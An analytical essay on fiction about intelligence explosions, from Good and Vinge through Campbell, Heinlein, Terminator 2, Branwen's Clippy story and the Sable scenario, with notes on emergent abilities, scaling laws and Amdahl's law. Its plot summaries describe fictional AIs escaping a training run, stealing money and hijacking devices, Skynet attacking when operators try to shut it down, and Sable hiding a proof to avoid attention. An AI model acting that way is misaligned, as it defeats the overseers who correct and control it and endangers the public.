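# The Intelligence Explosion in Fiction: Stories of AI Systems That Suddenly Become Far More Capable

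## What an intelligence explosion is and how the idea entered fiction

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs as machines help to design better machines. It ends in a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959 and coined the term in 1965. The idea has become a standard plot in science fiction, in which an AI system gets new computers or redesigns itself and surpasses the people who built it within days or even minutes.

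*The Last Evolution* (1932), by the American writer John W. Campbell, contains an early version of the scene, set in 2538. Invaders from another star have reached Earth, armed with a source of energy that humans and their thinking machines have known about for six centuries but never managed to tap. In a day, nearly all the machines together build a new one, F-1, with a far bigger case, stronger generators and a memory that holds all of science. F-1 becomes conscious, picks up a half-formed idea about the hydrogen atom from a human scientist called Roal, and builds F-2, a floating device half Roal's size. The effort burns out F-1's generators, and F-2 says that repairing F-1 would not be worthwhile, since "my type is better." F-2 then takes F-1 apart with a beam of light and starts making more machines.

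### Good's argument

A quarter of a century later, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) argued that something like this would really happen. The paper grew out of a lecture at IBM and is mostly about artificial neurons, with two paragraphs on the explosion on the last page. Good argued that once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one. People would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the result would be either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

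Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a critical size, so the world would go from having no very good machines to having a great many in a very short period. John von Neumann had proposed a similar threshold in 1949 lectures, which the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. He said that automata below a certain complexity can build only simpler automata, while any automaton above it can build one more complex than itself. The short transition worried Good, and he wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers to lengthen it and give people time to adapt.

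Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the path in more detail. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and much cheaper one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

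*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the best-known statement of the idea. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for this loop, in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems do the next round of work.

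Good's argument requires only that the machine be skilled at designing machines, so one that excelled at design but wrote bad poetry would start the loop just as well. The first round of improvement follows fairly easily, since a much better designer ought to be able to improve on a machine that people managed to design. The later rounds are less certain. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and researchers still dispute whether the loop would speed up or peter out. He supported his claim with a guess about cost. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. Much of the suddenness in Good's picture comes from this belief that an exceptional mind would not cost much more to build than an ordinary one.

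He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." This condition is odd because it relies on the machine for the instructions for controlling it. In 1959 he had instead asked that people give the machines "the aim of serving human beings." Today this is called alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intend. Docility is different from alignment, because a docile machine might have any aims and still do as it is told, while an aligned one might refuse an order for its owner's good. Stories have used both kinds of machine.

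Directly after the condition, Good added, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." "This point" could mean either the explosion or the need for docility. He went on to say that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, and discussed a story, which he did not name, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment." He had given nearly the same answer in 1962, when he suggested letting a selfish machine improve itself by becoming larger.

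### Butler and Campbell

The literature before Good supports him, although the oldest text usually cited is an essay. In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler warned that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves and act on their own. He wrote that humans would find themselves the inferior race "in the course of ages", and he called for war to the death against every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants have given up advanced machinery because they fear the same outcome. Butler described a form of evolution in which humans are the breeders. People make each generation of machines a little better than the last, and the takeover needs ages because it moves at the pace of human industry.

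Campbell anticipated most of Good's argument by 27 years. He changed who does the designing, and the pace increased as a result. F-1 takes a day to build, and F-2 apparently takes a matter of minutes. Roal contrasts this with biology, saying that flesh needs thousands of years to advance a step while the machines leap ahead overnight.

Campbell's story differs from Good's intelligence explosion in two ways. First, Campbell's machines reason in steady, exact steps and depend on people for leaps of thought. F-1 needs Roal's idea about hydrogen, and F-2 later builds on another of his hints, so humans remain part of the improvement process for as long as they exist. Second, the improvement stops, though Good gave no reason to expect a final stage. F-2 creates beings of pure force, and some 125,000 years later those beings still populate the Solar System with no better successor in sight, which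 explains the "last" in the title.

### Vinge's wall

In a short column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity," and the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives no earlier printed use of the word in this sense. The prospect was a problem for Vinge as a writer, and he said it already haunted a number of science-fiction writers because it made a realistic interstellar future impossible to extrapolate. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough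 for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge expanded the column into a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The published version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biology. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that authors who tried to tell specific stories about future technology now felt "an opaque wall across the future." Campbell, by then a magazine editor, had once rejected Vinge's story about a superhuman mind for much the same reason.

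Good's explosion is a claim about speed, while Vinge's singularity is the claim that we cannot foresee events once something cleverer than us drives them. Either could be true without the other. Vinge quoted Good's 1965 passage at length but left out the remark about science fiction, which is odd for a novelist. He praised Good for capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that he had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is a little unfair, because Good had mentioned extermination in his first paragraph on the subject. But it does apply to his condition that the machine be docile, which he stated and then hardly examined.

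In 2003 Vinge wrote notes on the essay that appear in the 2013 reprint of *Technological Singularity*. One discusses what researchers call takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years or more. Vinge's "hard takeoff" takes only a few hundred hours, around two weeks, which leaves almost no time for planning. His "soft takeoff" takes decades, perhaps more than a century. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, in which the change comes from biology rather than computers. In another note he admitted that science-fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. He had used one himself in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), where, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* recounts, the characters pass the crucial period in suspended time and come out when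 it is over.

### Waking up, growing and redesigning

Stories often combine three events that need not happen together. F-1 is larger than any machine before it, becomes conscious, and designs its own replacement, all within a few paragraphs.

An awakening is the plot event in which a machine becomes self-aware. Good's argument doesn't depend on one, because the loop of self-improvement would work just as well in a machine that wasn't conscious. He wondered whether a machine could feel pain, but he treated this as an ethical question. A machine could also become self-aware without becoming more intelligent. Vinge blurs this distinction slightly in his essay, where he writes of computers that are "awake" and networks that may "wake up" when he means that they become superhumanly intelligent.

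Growth depends on compute, or computing power, which is measured in operations or in chips multiplied by time. Present-day AI systems use compute for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which happens each time somebody uses the model. More chips for inference let a finished model answer faster, work longer on a problem or run in more copies, but they leave the model unchanged. More chips for training can produce a better model, but only after a new training run. A scene in which a character plugs in extra hardware and the machine immediately becomes cleverer usually confuses inference with training.

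Vinge saw that speed alone has limits. He called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman," and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Size may also have limits. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good considered whether a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced," just as a business can grow too large to organise. He thought, though, that there were better explanations for why people are not cleverer.

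Only the third event, in which a machine improves its own design or builds a better successor, is recursive self-improvement, and only in this event does each improvement help produce the next. A delivery of new computers is a one-time gain, and it starts an explosion only if the machine uses them to find a better design or to get more computers. Good does not address this point in his replies to the selfish machine.

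### The parts of the plot

The standard story has six parts in order, though individual works omit or reorder some of them. If there is an awakening, it usually comes between the first part and the second.

1. The builders give the machine more hardware, or it takes some for itself.
2. It improves its own design or builds a successor, and the new version does the next round.
3. The result is a mind that its makers cannot follow, and the author has to find a way to put it on the page.
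4. The makers have to decide whether to believe what it tells them.
5. They try to confine it, bind it with rules or switch it off.
6. The machine uses its power, for people or against them, or it ignores them.

Campbell's story has the first three parts. Roal trusts F-1 and F-2 without discussion and never considers restraining them, so the fifth part appears only among the machines. F-2 builds a power plant nearly 500 feet high and uses it to make a small sphere of pure force. The sphere calls F-2 inefficient and fires on it, and F-2 destroys the sphere with a beam from the plant. A second sphere is friendlier and sends the invaders home, but by then they have killed everyone on Earth except Roal and one colleague.

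## Machines that wake up when hardware is added

Campbell's F-1 became conscious and then designed its successor. In many later stories, a machine gains more parts or connections until a mind appears, and nobody has to think of a better design. Four well-known versions, published between 1954 and 1991, differ in how long the change takes and who sees it happen.

### Four awakenings

The shortest of these stories is Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), at about 250 words. Dwar Ev solders the last connection with gold, then throws a switch that joins the giant computers of all 96 billion inhabited planets in the universe into one "super-calculator" with the knowledge of every galaxy. His colleague Dwar Reyn asks it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a clear sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

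All the computers in Brown's story existed the day before, and only the links between them are new. The change is instantaneous, and trillions of people are watching. The lightning is hard to explain, since even a machine with complete knowledge of physics would need equipment to produce it. But Brown was writing a joke, and it works because he leaves this unexplained.

Arthur C. Clarke's *Dial F for Frankenstein* (1965, although History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* gives 1961) is about the telephone network. It opens with every telephone in the world ringing at 0150 Greenwich Mean Time on 1 December, according to a reply that quotes the line under merocet's *Help me find an old sci-fi short story* (2006), a question on the forum Ask MetaFilter. The network itself is making the calls. In a summary by the journalist John Markoff, quoted by History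 of Information, the increasingly interconnected network behaves like a newborn baby and causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. A subscriber to NANOG, a mailing list for people who run internet networks, recalled the line that the telephone bell "had tolled for the human race."

In Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", as in Brown's story, a network wakes up when connections are added. The first sign is ringing telephones, which don't tell the people who hear them what has happened. The network is like a newborn and has no plans to conquer anybody, so the damage seems to come from how much it can reach. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, has nevertheless credited the story as an inspiration.

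Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) has the most detailed account of the four. The Lunar Authority, which governs a penal colony on the Moon, installs a computer to calculate trajectories for unmanned freighters and run the catapult that launches them. This takes up less than one percent of the machine's time, so the Authority keeps giving it more jobs and hardware, including memory banks, "associational neural nets", a supply of random numbers and devices for directing other computers. By its third year it has one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has neurons, and it wakes up. By May 2075 it also runs the Moon's telephones, the Authority's payroll, and the air, water and sewage of several settlements.

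Only Mannie, the contractor who repairs the computer and calls it Mike, notices that it has woken up. One day he gets an answer with something extra in it, so he tries a hundred odd questions. Two of the answers surprise him and convince him that Mike is awake, but he doubts it again by the time he gets home. Within a week he is sure. He tells nobody, because he can't picture himself informing the Warden that the computer has come alive. The staff in charge of Mike sit in an outer room and see only his outputs. Mike has been awake for about a year when the novel begins, but he can't say exactly when he woke because nobody programmed him to record it.

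Heinlein credits Mike's design and learning as well as the added hardware. Mike's makers designed him to give tentative answers from incomplete data, and Mannie says that he started with some free will and acquired more "as he was added to and as he learned." Mike also reads constantly, and once he has a camera that can handle paper, he reads everything he can get. Heinlein treats speed as separate from having a mind. A computer in Buenos Aires, a tenth of Mike's size, answers faster, but nothing suggests that it has woken up.

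The most famous awakening is Skynet's, in the film *Terminator 2* (1991). A robot from the future explains that a company called Cyberdyne will become the largest supplier of military computers, which will fly stealth bombers without crews and with a perfect record. Congress then funds Skynet, and the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. According to the dialogue on IMDb's page for the film, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, "begins to learn at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet launches its missiles at Russia.

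About 25 days pass between the two dates. A quantity grows geometrically when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If Skynet's learning doubled every day, it would grow by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, over those 25 days. But the film doesn't give a doubling time or identify the quantity that is growing. Doubling every week would give a factor of about 12, growth of one percent a day would give about 1.3, and doubling every hour would give a number with 181 digits. All of these rates are geometric, so the phrase sounds exact but doesn't establish how fast Skynet learns.

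Skynet also fits the pattern less well than its reputation suggests, because the robot mentions no new hardware after 4 August. The military has already connected many machines to Skynet and put it in charge of them, and it then learns for more than three weeks. The least believable detail is the time of 2:14 a.m., because nobody has an instrument that could time the start of self-awareness to the minute. Mannie's week of doubt seems much more realistic.

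### The idea of a threshold

All four stories are based, to some degree, on the idea that a mind appears by itself once a machine has enough parts or connections. Mannie states this idea directly when he says that psychologists of his time believe self-awareness arises automatically in any brain with a very high number of "associational paths," and that he can't see why it matters whether the paths are protein or platinum.

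Campbell's story shows that writers had the idea by 1932, before electronic computers existed. The comparison between brains and telephone exchanges is older. In *The Grammar of Science* (1892), the statistician Karl Pearson likened the mind to a clerk in a central telephone exchange, who can get no closer to his customers than his end of the wires. A nervous system and an exchange both contain many simple units that pass signals to one another. In Clarke's story there is no clerk, and the telephone network itself becomes conscious.

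The comparison became more exact in the 1940s. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of idealised neurons that either fire or do not could carry out logical operations. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) then treated control and communication in animals and machines as a single subject, and Brown uses the same word when he calls his computer a "cybernetics machine." If a neuron was a kind of switch, people could compare the number of switches in a machine with the number of neurons in a brain, as Heinlein does.

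Scientists of the time also discussed thresholds. Von Neumann's minimum complexity for automata concerned what a machine could build, and Good's critical size concerned when a machine would become useful. In 1950, Alan Turing compared minds to an atomic pile, in which a disturbance dies away if the pile is below a certain size and grows if the pile is larger. He was concerned with whether one idea would set off others. None of these thresholds was for self-awareness, and the step from them to consciousness was made mostly in fiction.

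Neuron count has become a less convincing explanation of consciousness since Heinlein wrote. He gave the human brain about ten billion neurons, but the usual estimate is now 86 billion, which would give Mike only about a sixth as many as a human. A bigger problem is that about four fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement, and the few people born without one are still conscious. The arrangement of the neurons evidently matters a great deal, so it seems unlikely that a brain or machine becomes conscious just by having enough of them.

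### Linked computers and conscious ones

Another problem with Brown's and Clarke's stories is that linking computers does not turn them into one program. A cable lets one machine send data to another, but each keeps running whatever it was running before. To make them work together, someone has to write software that divides up a task, sends the intermediate results to the right places and combines them at the end, and Brown mentions no such software. When engineers train an AI model on thousands of chips, the chips act as one machine only because software of this kind coordinates them.

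An old telephone exchange is even less likely to wake up than a computer. It connected two callers and then cleared the line, and nothing they said changed its wiring, whereas a brain changes its connections as it learns. Other writers have handled the problem better. The American and Soviet defence computers in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) at least work out a common language once they are linked. By the third Terminator film (2003), Skynet has become a program that spreads through the internet like a virus, which is easier to believe because the computers are all running the same software.

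The internet now connects billions of computers, most of them far more powerful than any that existed in 1965, and it shows no sign of being a single mind. A believer in the threshold could reply that the network is still too small, or that it has woken up without anyone noticing, just as almost nobody notices Mike. Either reply would be hard to disprove, but this counts against the idea, because it predicts very little if nobody can say where the threshold is or tell when a network has crossed it.

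A machine also doesn't need consciousness to be capable or dangerous. Chess programs have long been stronger than any human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are aware of the board. In Heinlein's novel, waking up makes Mike lonely and gives him a childish sense of humour, but nothing in the book suggests he needed to be conscious to calculate trajectories. Mannie is called in because Mike has issued a janitor a pay cheque for ten million billion dollars as a joke. Mannie worries that the next joke will be to leave the oxygen out of the air or run the sewage backwards. His worry is sensible, but an ordinary bug could do the same, since the Authority has connected its computer to the air supply.

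The point applies even more strongly to Skynet. The more dangerous of its two dates is 4 August, when the military takes people out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Skynet's later awakening gives the film a villain with a motive, but the computer already controls the missiles by then. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If that system, which nobody thinks was self-aware, had also controlled the response, its mistake might have started a nuclear war.

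### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some evidence for the threshold comes from trained neural networks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. According to *Emergence* (2025), they drew on the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" for the idea that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. In a typical case, researchers give a model a few worked examples of a task and then a new problem. Models up to a certain size do no better than chance, and larger ones do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding among the abilities that have seemed to appear this way.

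This resembles Mike's history, in which the Authority keeps adding neurons until something new appears. In 2023, however, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives no credit unless every digit is right. As models get larger, their chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. If the digits are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from about 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and then 100%. The graph looks flat and then shoots up, even though accuracy on each digit has risen steadily.

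*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the sharp jumps turn into a predictable curve when researchers use smoother measures, such as the probability that a model gives to each correct word. This fits with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and its compute, data or size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says a test that mixes easy and hard questions can also create a false jump by hiding smoother progress within each group. It advises anyone who claims a jump to try a continuous score, separate the questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples and look for earlier changes inside the network.

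Removing the worked examples matters because the jumps have another possible explanation. Lu and colleagues (2024), quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that the supposedly new abilities are a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives a version of this argument that also includes instruction tuning, extra training that makes a model better at following instructions. On this view, a larger model may simply have become better at working out what the tester wants, without gaining a separate ability to reason. The same paper notes that some researchers call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it, and such an ability could still have grown smoothly.

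Neither explanation accounts for every case. Du and colleagues found that abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss, its error in predicting text, falls to a certain level, and that this threshold remains when they use continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had acknowledged that some jumps might be genuine.

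The dispute has narrowed since 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the errors on individual examples and in the networks' internal representations. They still don't know which of the sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the underlying mechanism.

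Induction heads, one of the best-studied cases, are small components of a language model that continue a repeated pattern, so that after A B C A B they predict C. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these components formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. The models became much better at using earlier text during the same window, although their overall error curve showed only a small bump. The researchers then changed the models' design to make the components easier to form. With this change, deeper models gained the ability earlier, and single-layer models, which otherwise never develop it, gained it too. This is fairly strong evidence that the components caused the improvement.

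A sudden change in behaviour can also have a gradual cause. In grokking, a neural network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones for a long time, then abruptly starts getting the new ones right. Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined networks learning clock arithmetic and found that the general solution had been developing throughout the period of failure. Performance jumped when this solution was complete and training removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical findings from such experiments apply to large language models.

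These results support only a weak version of the threshold idea. Much of the best evidence comes from single training runs, in which the network gets more training but stays the same size. Brown's computers get new connections but no training. Mike is a better match because he has neural nets and reads everything, and Skynet's three weeks of learning without new hardware look rather like a training run. But the abilities in these experiments are narrow, such as continuing a pattern or adding on a clock face, and none of the experiments measures self-awareness.

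Barez and colleagues treat the jumps as a safety problem because, if a dangerous ability can appear after a small increase in size or training, tests on an earlier version of a model give limited assurance about the finished one. Forecasts can help to some extent. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which makes the jump appear in less capable models, and measured how far it moved as they added more training data. They could then predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

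## Stories in which extra computing power makes an AI smarter, and what it does in practice

Heinlein counts Mike's neurons but never estimates how much smarter each delivery of hardware makes him. Two later stories, both by writers who follow AI research closely, attempt an estimate and give enough figures for a reader to check it. In one, a small AI model takes over about a billion machines. In the other, a company runs its new model on 200,000 chips for a night.

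### A small model with a billion machines

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) tries to imagine a fast takeoff using only the kinds of neural network and scaling effect that researchers already knew about. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a training run because a reviewer has asked for error bars, then goes out drinking. The model, HQU, is small by the company's standards, and the run is too small to need reporting under an international agreement. At about 3 a.m., with nobody watching, the model suddenly gets better at a group of tasks and forms a concept of itself. It has also read about a villainous AI called Clippy, and it begins to act as Clippy would. It escapes through a vulnerability in a website it can reach during training and copies itself to somebody else's cloud server.

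The server is so small that Clippy runs as if it were on a laptop. It steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency and rents chips at $50 million an hour, which increases its compute more than 100-fold. The rented chips are too varied and too slowly connected to train a new model, so Clippy uses them for search, simulating large numbers of possible actions before it picks one. The search finds a security flaw that gives it about a billion devices with useful processors, bringing the total increase in its compute to more than 10,000-fold. On Tuesday most of these devices start training Clippy2, a successor a thousand times larger, which comes online on Thursday.

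Most of the figures are consistent. HQU trained for a day on 4,096 chips, each equivalent to at least eight ordinary devices, for a total of 32,768 devices. A billion is about 30,000 times as many, so "more than 10,000" is fair. Branwen also says that Clippy used about 100,000 times HQU's compute in its first week, with half the devices doing research. Half a billion devices running for seven days would use 107,000 times the compute of HQU's run.

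Branwen credits Clippy with 90% of all the compute ever spent on the largest runs, which looks too low. In the story, HQU is a hundredth of the size of the largest run ever, which puts Clippy at about 1,000 times the record. If the record doubles every 18 months, as it does there, all the earlier record runs together equal about one more run of the latest size, so Clippy's share would be 99.8%. It would be 90% only if there had been about 110 runs as large as the record.

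### What a thousandfold increase buys

Branwen guesses that ten times the compute for search is worth about 200 Elo points. Elo ratings come from chess, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player *d* points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a win. Branwen says that 200 points would turn a 50% chance into perhaps 75%, and the formula gives 76%. If each further tenfold increase adds another 200 points, the results are as follows.

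| Increase in compute | Elo points gained | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 200 | 76% |
| 100 times | 400 | 91% |
| 1,000 times | 600 | 97% |
| 10,000 times | 800 | 99% |

The guess of 200 Elo points is reasonable for chess, where programmers used to expect 50 to 70 points for every doubling of speed. It is harder to apply to what Clippy does, because Branwen extends the gain to "games" such as proving theorems and analysing source code. Proving a theorem doesn't involve beating an opponent, so a program that wins 99% of its games against last week's version might still fail at the same hard problem. Branwen seems to see the difficulty, because the story drops Elo points as meaningless after the 10,000-fold increase.

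Because Clippy2 is 1,000 times larger than the first Clippy, Branwen calls it "something like log(1000) ~ '7× smarter'." Branwen assumes here that intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, but the logarithm is 3 in base 10 and about 10 in base 2, so the same reasoning would also make Clippy2 three or ten times smarter.

A bigger problem is that a logarithm gives the amount added, but "times smarter" is a ratio. If Clippy began at the story's reporting limit of 50,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second), multiplying that by 1,000 would raise its logarithm by 64%. If we counted the same compute in single operations, the logarithm would rise by only 12%. Such a ratio means little unless we define zero intelligence. The line is probably half a joke, and nothing later in the plot depends on it.

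The largest single jump in the story, to Clippy2, comes from a better training method, which Clippy finds with the help of the stolen hardware. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a developer who enlarges a language model should enlarge its training data in about the same proportion. By that rule, a model 1,000 times larger needs 1,000 times the data and about a million times the compute, which is ten times what Clippy has used by the end of the week. Branwen admits that the ordinary method would take decades, so he has Clippy invent one that takes days. Cutting even one decade to the two days between Tuesday and Thursday is a speedup of about 1,800 times.

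### Sable's night of mathematics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-fiction book with a story in the middle. In the story, a company called Galvanic has just trained a model named Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic tests Sable by running it for 16 hours on 200,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Sable works on a set of hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out.

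Sable has a long-term memory and reasons in vectors, lists of 16,384 numbers, whereas most models reason in words. It also performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law". *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the video channel AI in Context, quotes the book's explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine 200,000 brains that share their memories and whatever they learn, rather than 200,000 people talking to each other.

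They also calculate that 200,000 GPUs, each producing 100 vectors a second, would produce 1.15 trillion vectors in 16 hours. If a vector is worth one English word, they write, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to get through them. That estimate rounds the total down to a trillion, and the full total gives about 16,400 years.

The same calculation can be done for a single GPU, which in 16 hours produces 5.76 million vectors, as many as the same person could produce in 30 days. Sable's night therefore equals either one thinker working for 16,400 years or 200,000 thinkers working for a month each. These are very different, because a month is a short time to spend on the Riemann hypothesis, however many people work on it. The book uses parallel scaling to get from one description to the other.

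The sharing would be hard to build as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it. If each number in a vector takes two bytes, one GPU produces about 3.3 megabytes a second, which is easy to send. But a GPU receiving every vector from all the others would have to take in about 655 gigabytes a second, 13 times what a 400-gigabit network link can carry, and then use 20 million vectors a second. A real version would have to pass on summaries, somewhat as people do when they talk to each other, and somebody, or Sable itself, would have to decide what to leave out.

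SuperSummary says that Sable uses only about 13,000 of its parallel threads to work on the mathematical problems and the rest to learn and improve how it thinks. If each GPU runs one thread, the problems get 6.5% of the hardware. Sable solves a few of them. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but does not, because the proof would attract attention.

AI in Context dropped much of this from its 40-minute video retelling. Its Sable has no humanlike memory, reasons in tokens as current language models do, and runs as many separate copies with no shared mind. The video also leaves out the Riemann hypothesis. The makers wanted a simpler story and a more familiar machine, and they argue that a dangerous scenario may not need any major breakthrough in design. Their version is easier to believe, but it drops the 16,400 years. The copies can share what they learn only by writing it down for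 one another or by retraining.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat hardware as enough by itself, either. After Sable escapes, its central copy runs on 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of what it had on the first night, and it doesn't manage to redesign itself until three years later.

### What more machines give a real system

A developer with more chips can spend them on a larger training run. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as training compute rises. They found a power law, in which multiplying the compute by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Their exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). A thousand times the compute lowers it by 29%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. The curve must eventually flatten, because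 no model could perfectly predict what people write.

An 11% fall in loss from spending ten times as much on computing power can hide a large gain on difficult words, because loss is an average over all text and most words are easy to predict. Kaplan's law also does not predict which abilities a model will gain, since these can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

More compute can also go into longer reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on mathematics and programming when they write more of them. OpenAI's 2024 charts for its o1 model showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising roughly with the logarithm of the compute used for reasoning. But each step depends on the one before, so a hundred times as many chips won't finish a chain of reasoning a hundred times sooner.

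Extra chips can instead run more copies of a model, which is how companies serve millions of users at once. This multiplies the work done without changing the quality of any single answer. Because the copies have the same training, they make many of the same mistakes.

Copies are most useful when they all attempt the same problem. If a model has a 1% chance of solving it on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and over 99% in 500. A model that fails almost every time can therefore look very capable to somebody who sees only the best result.

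This only works if someone can recognise the successful attempt. In mathematics a computer can do it if the model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, in which software checks each step. No such check exists for business plans or peace treaties, so a person choosing among a hundred of them may pick a bad one. Repetition also doesn't help with a problem that the model has no chance of solving.

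Finally, better hardware can run the same model faster. Clippy breaks into an experimental supercomputer that holds only a few copies of it at a time but runs each perhaps a thousand times faster. Speed matters a great deal in a race, such as one against people trying to shut off the network.

### Waiting for the slowest part

Adding machines speeds up a job only up to a limit, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If a share *p* of the job can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, *n* machines finish it 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times as fast as one. A job that is 95% parallel runs 19.6 times as fast on 1,000 machines. More machines can never make it more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% still takes as long as before.

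Branwen applies the law to the government's model, LevAIthan. It is far larger than HQU, but its designers have made it safe by splitting it into small parts that exchange messages people can read. The parts work faster than people can check the messages. When LevAIthan finally produces a warning about Clippy, its managers decide to rerun the whole process to make sure, and Clippy destroys LevAIthan before they finish.

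The same formula greatly reduces Sable's 16,400 years of thinking in one night. Each of its 200,000 GPUs does a month of human thinking in that time. If 5% of a proof has to be worked out in order, all the GPUs together finish it only 20 times faster than one would, so the night amounts to about 20 months of thinking. If only a thousandth of the work is sequential, it amounts to about 82 years. Nobody knows how much of the work on a major theorem is sequential, but mathematicians usually need one idea before they can look for the next.

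However, Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed job. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get more machines usually take on bigger jobs. A search for a proof can always use more machines to follow more routes at once, so the limit mostly affects how fast a system can finish one line of thought, and has much less effect on how many it can explore.

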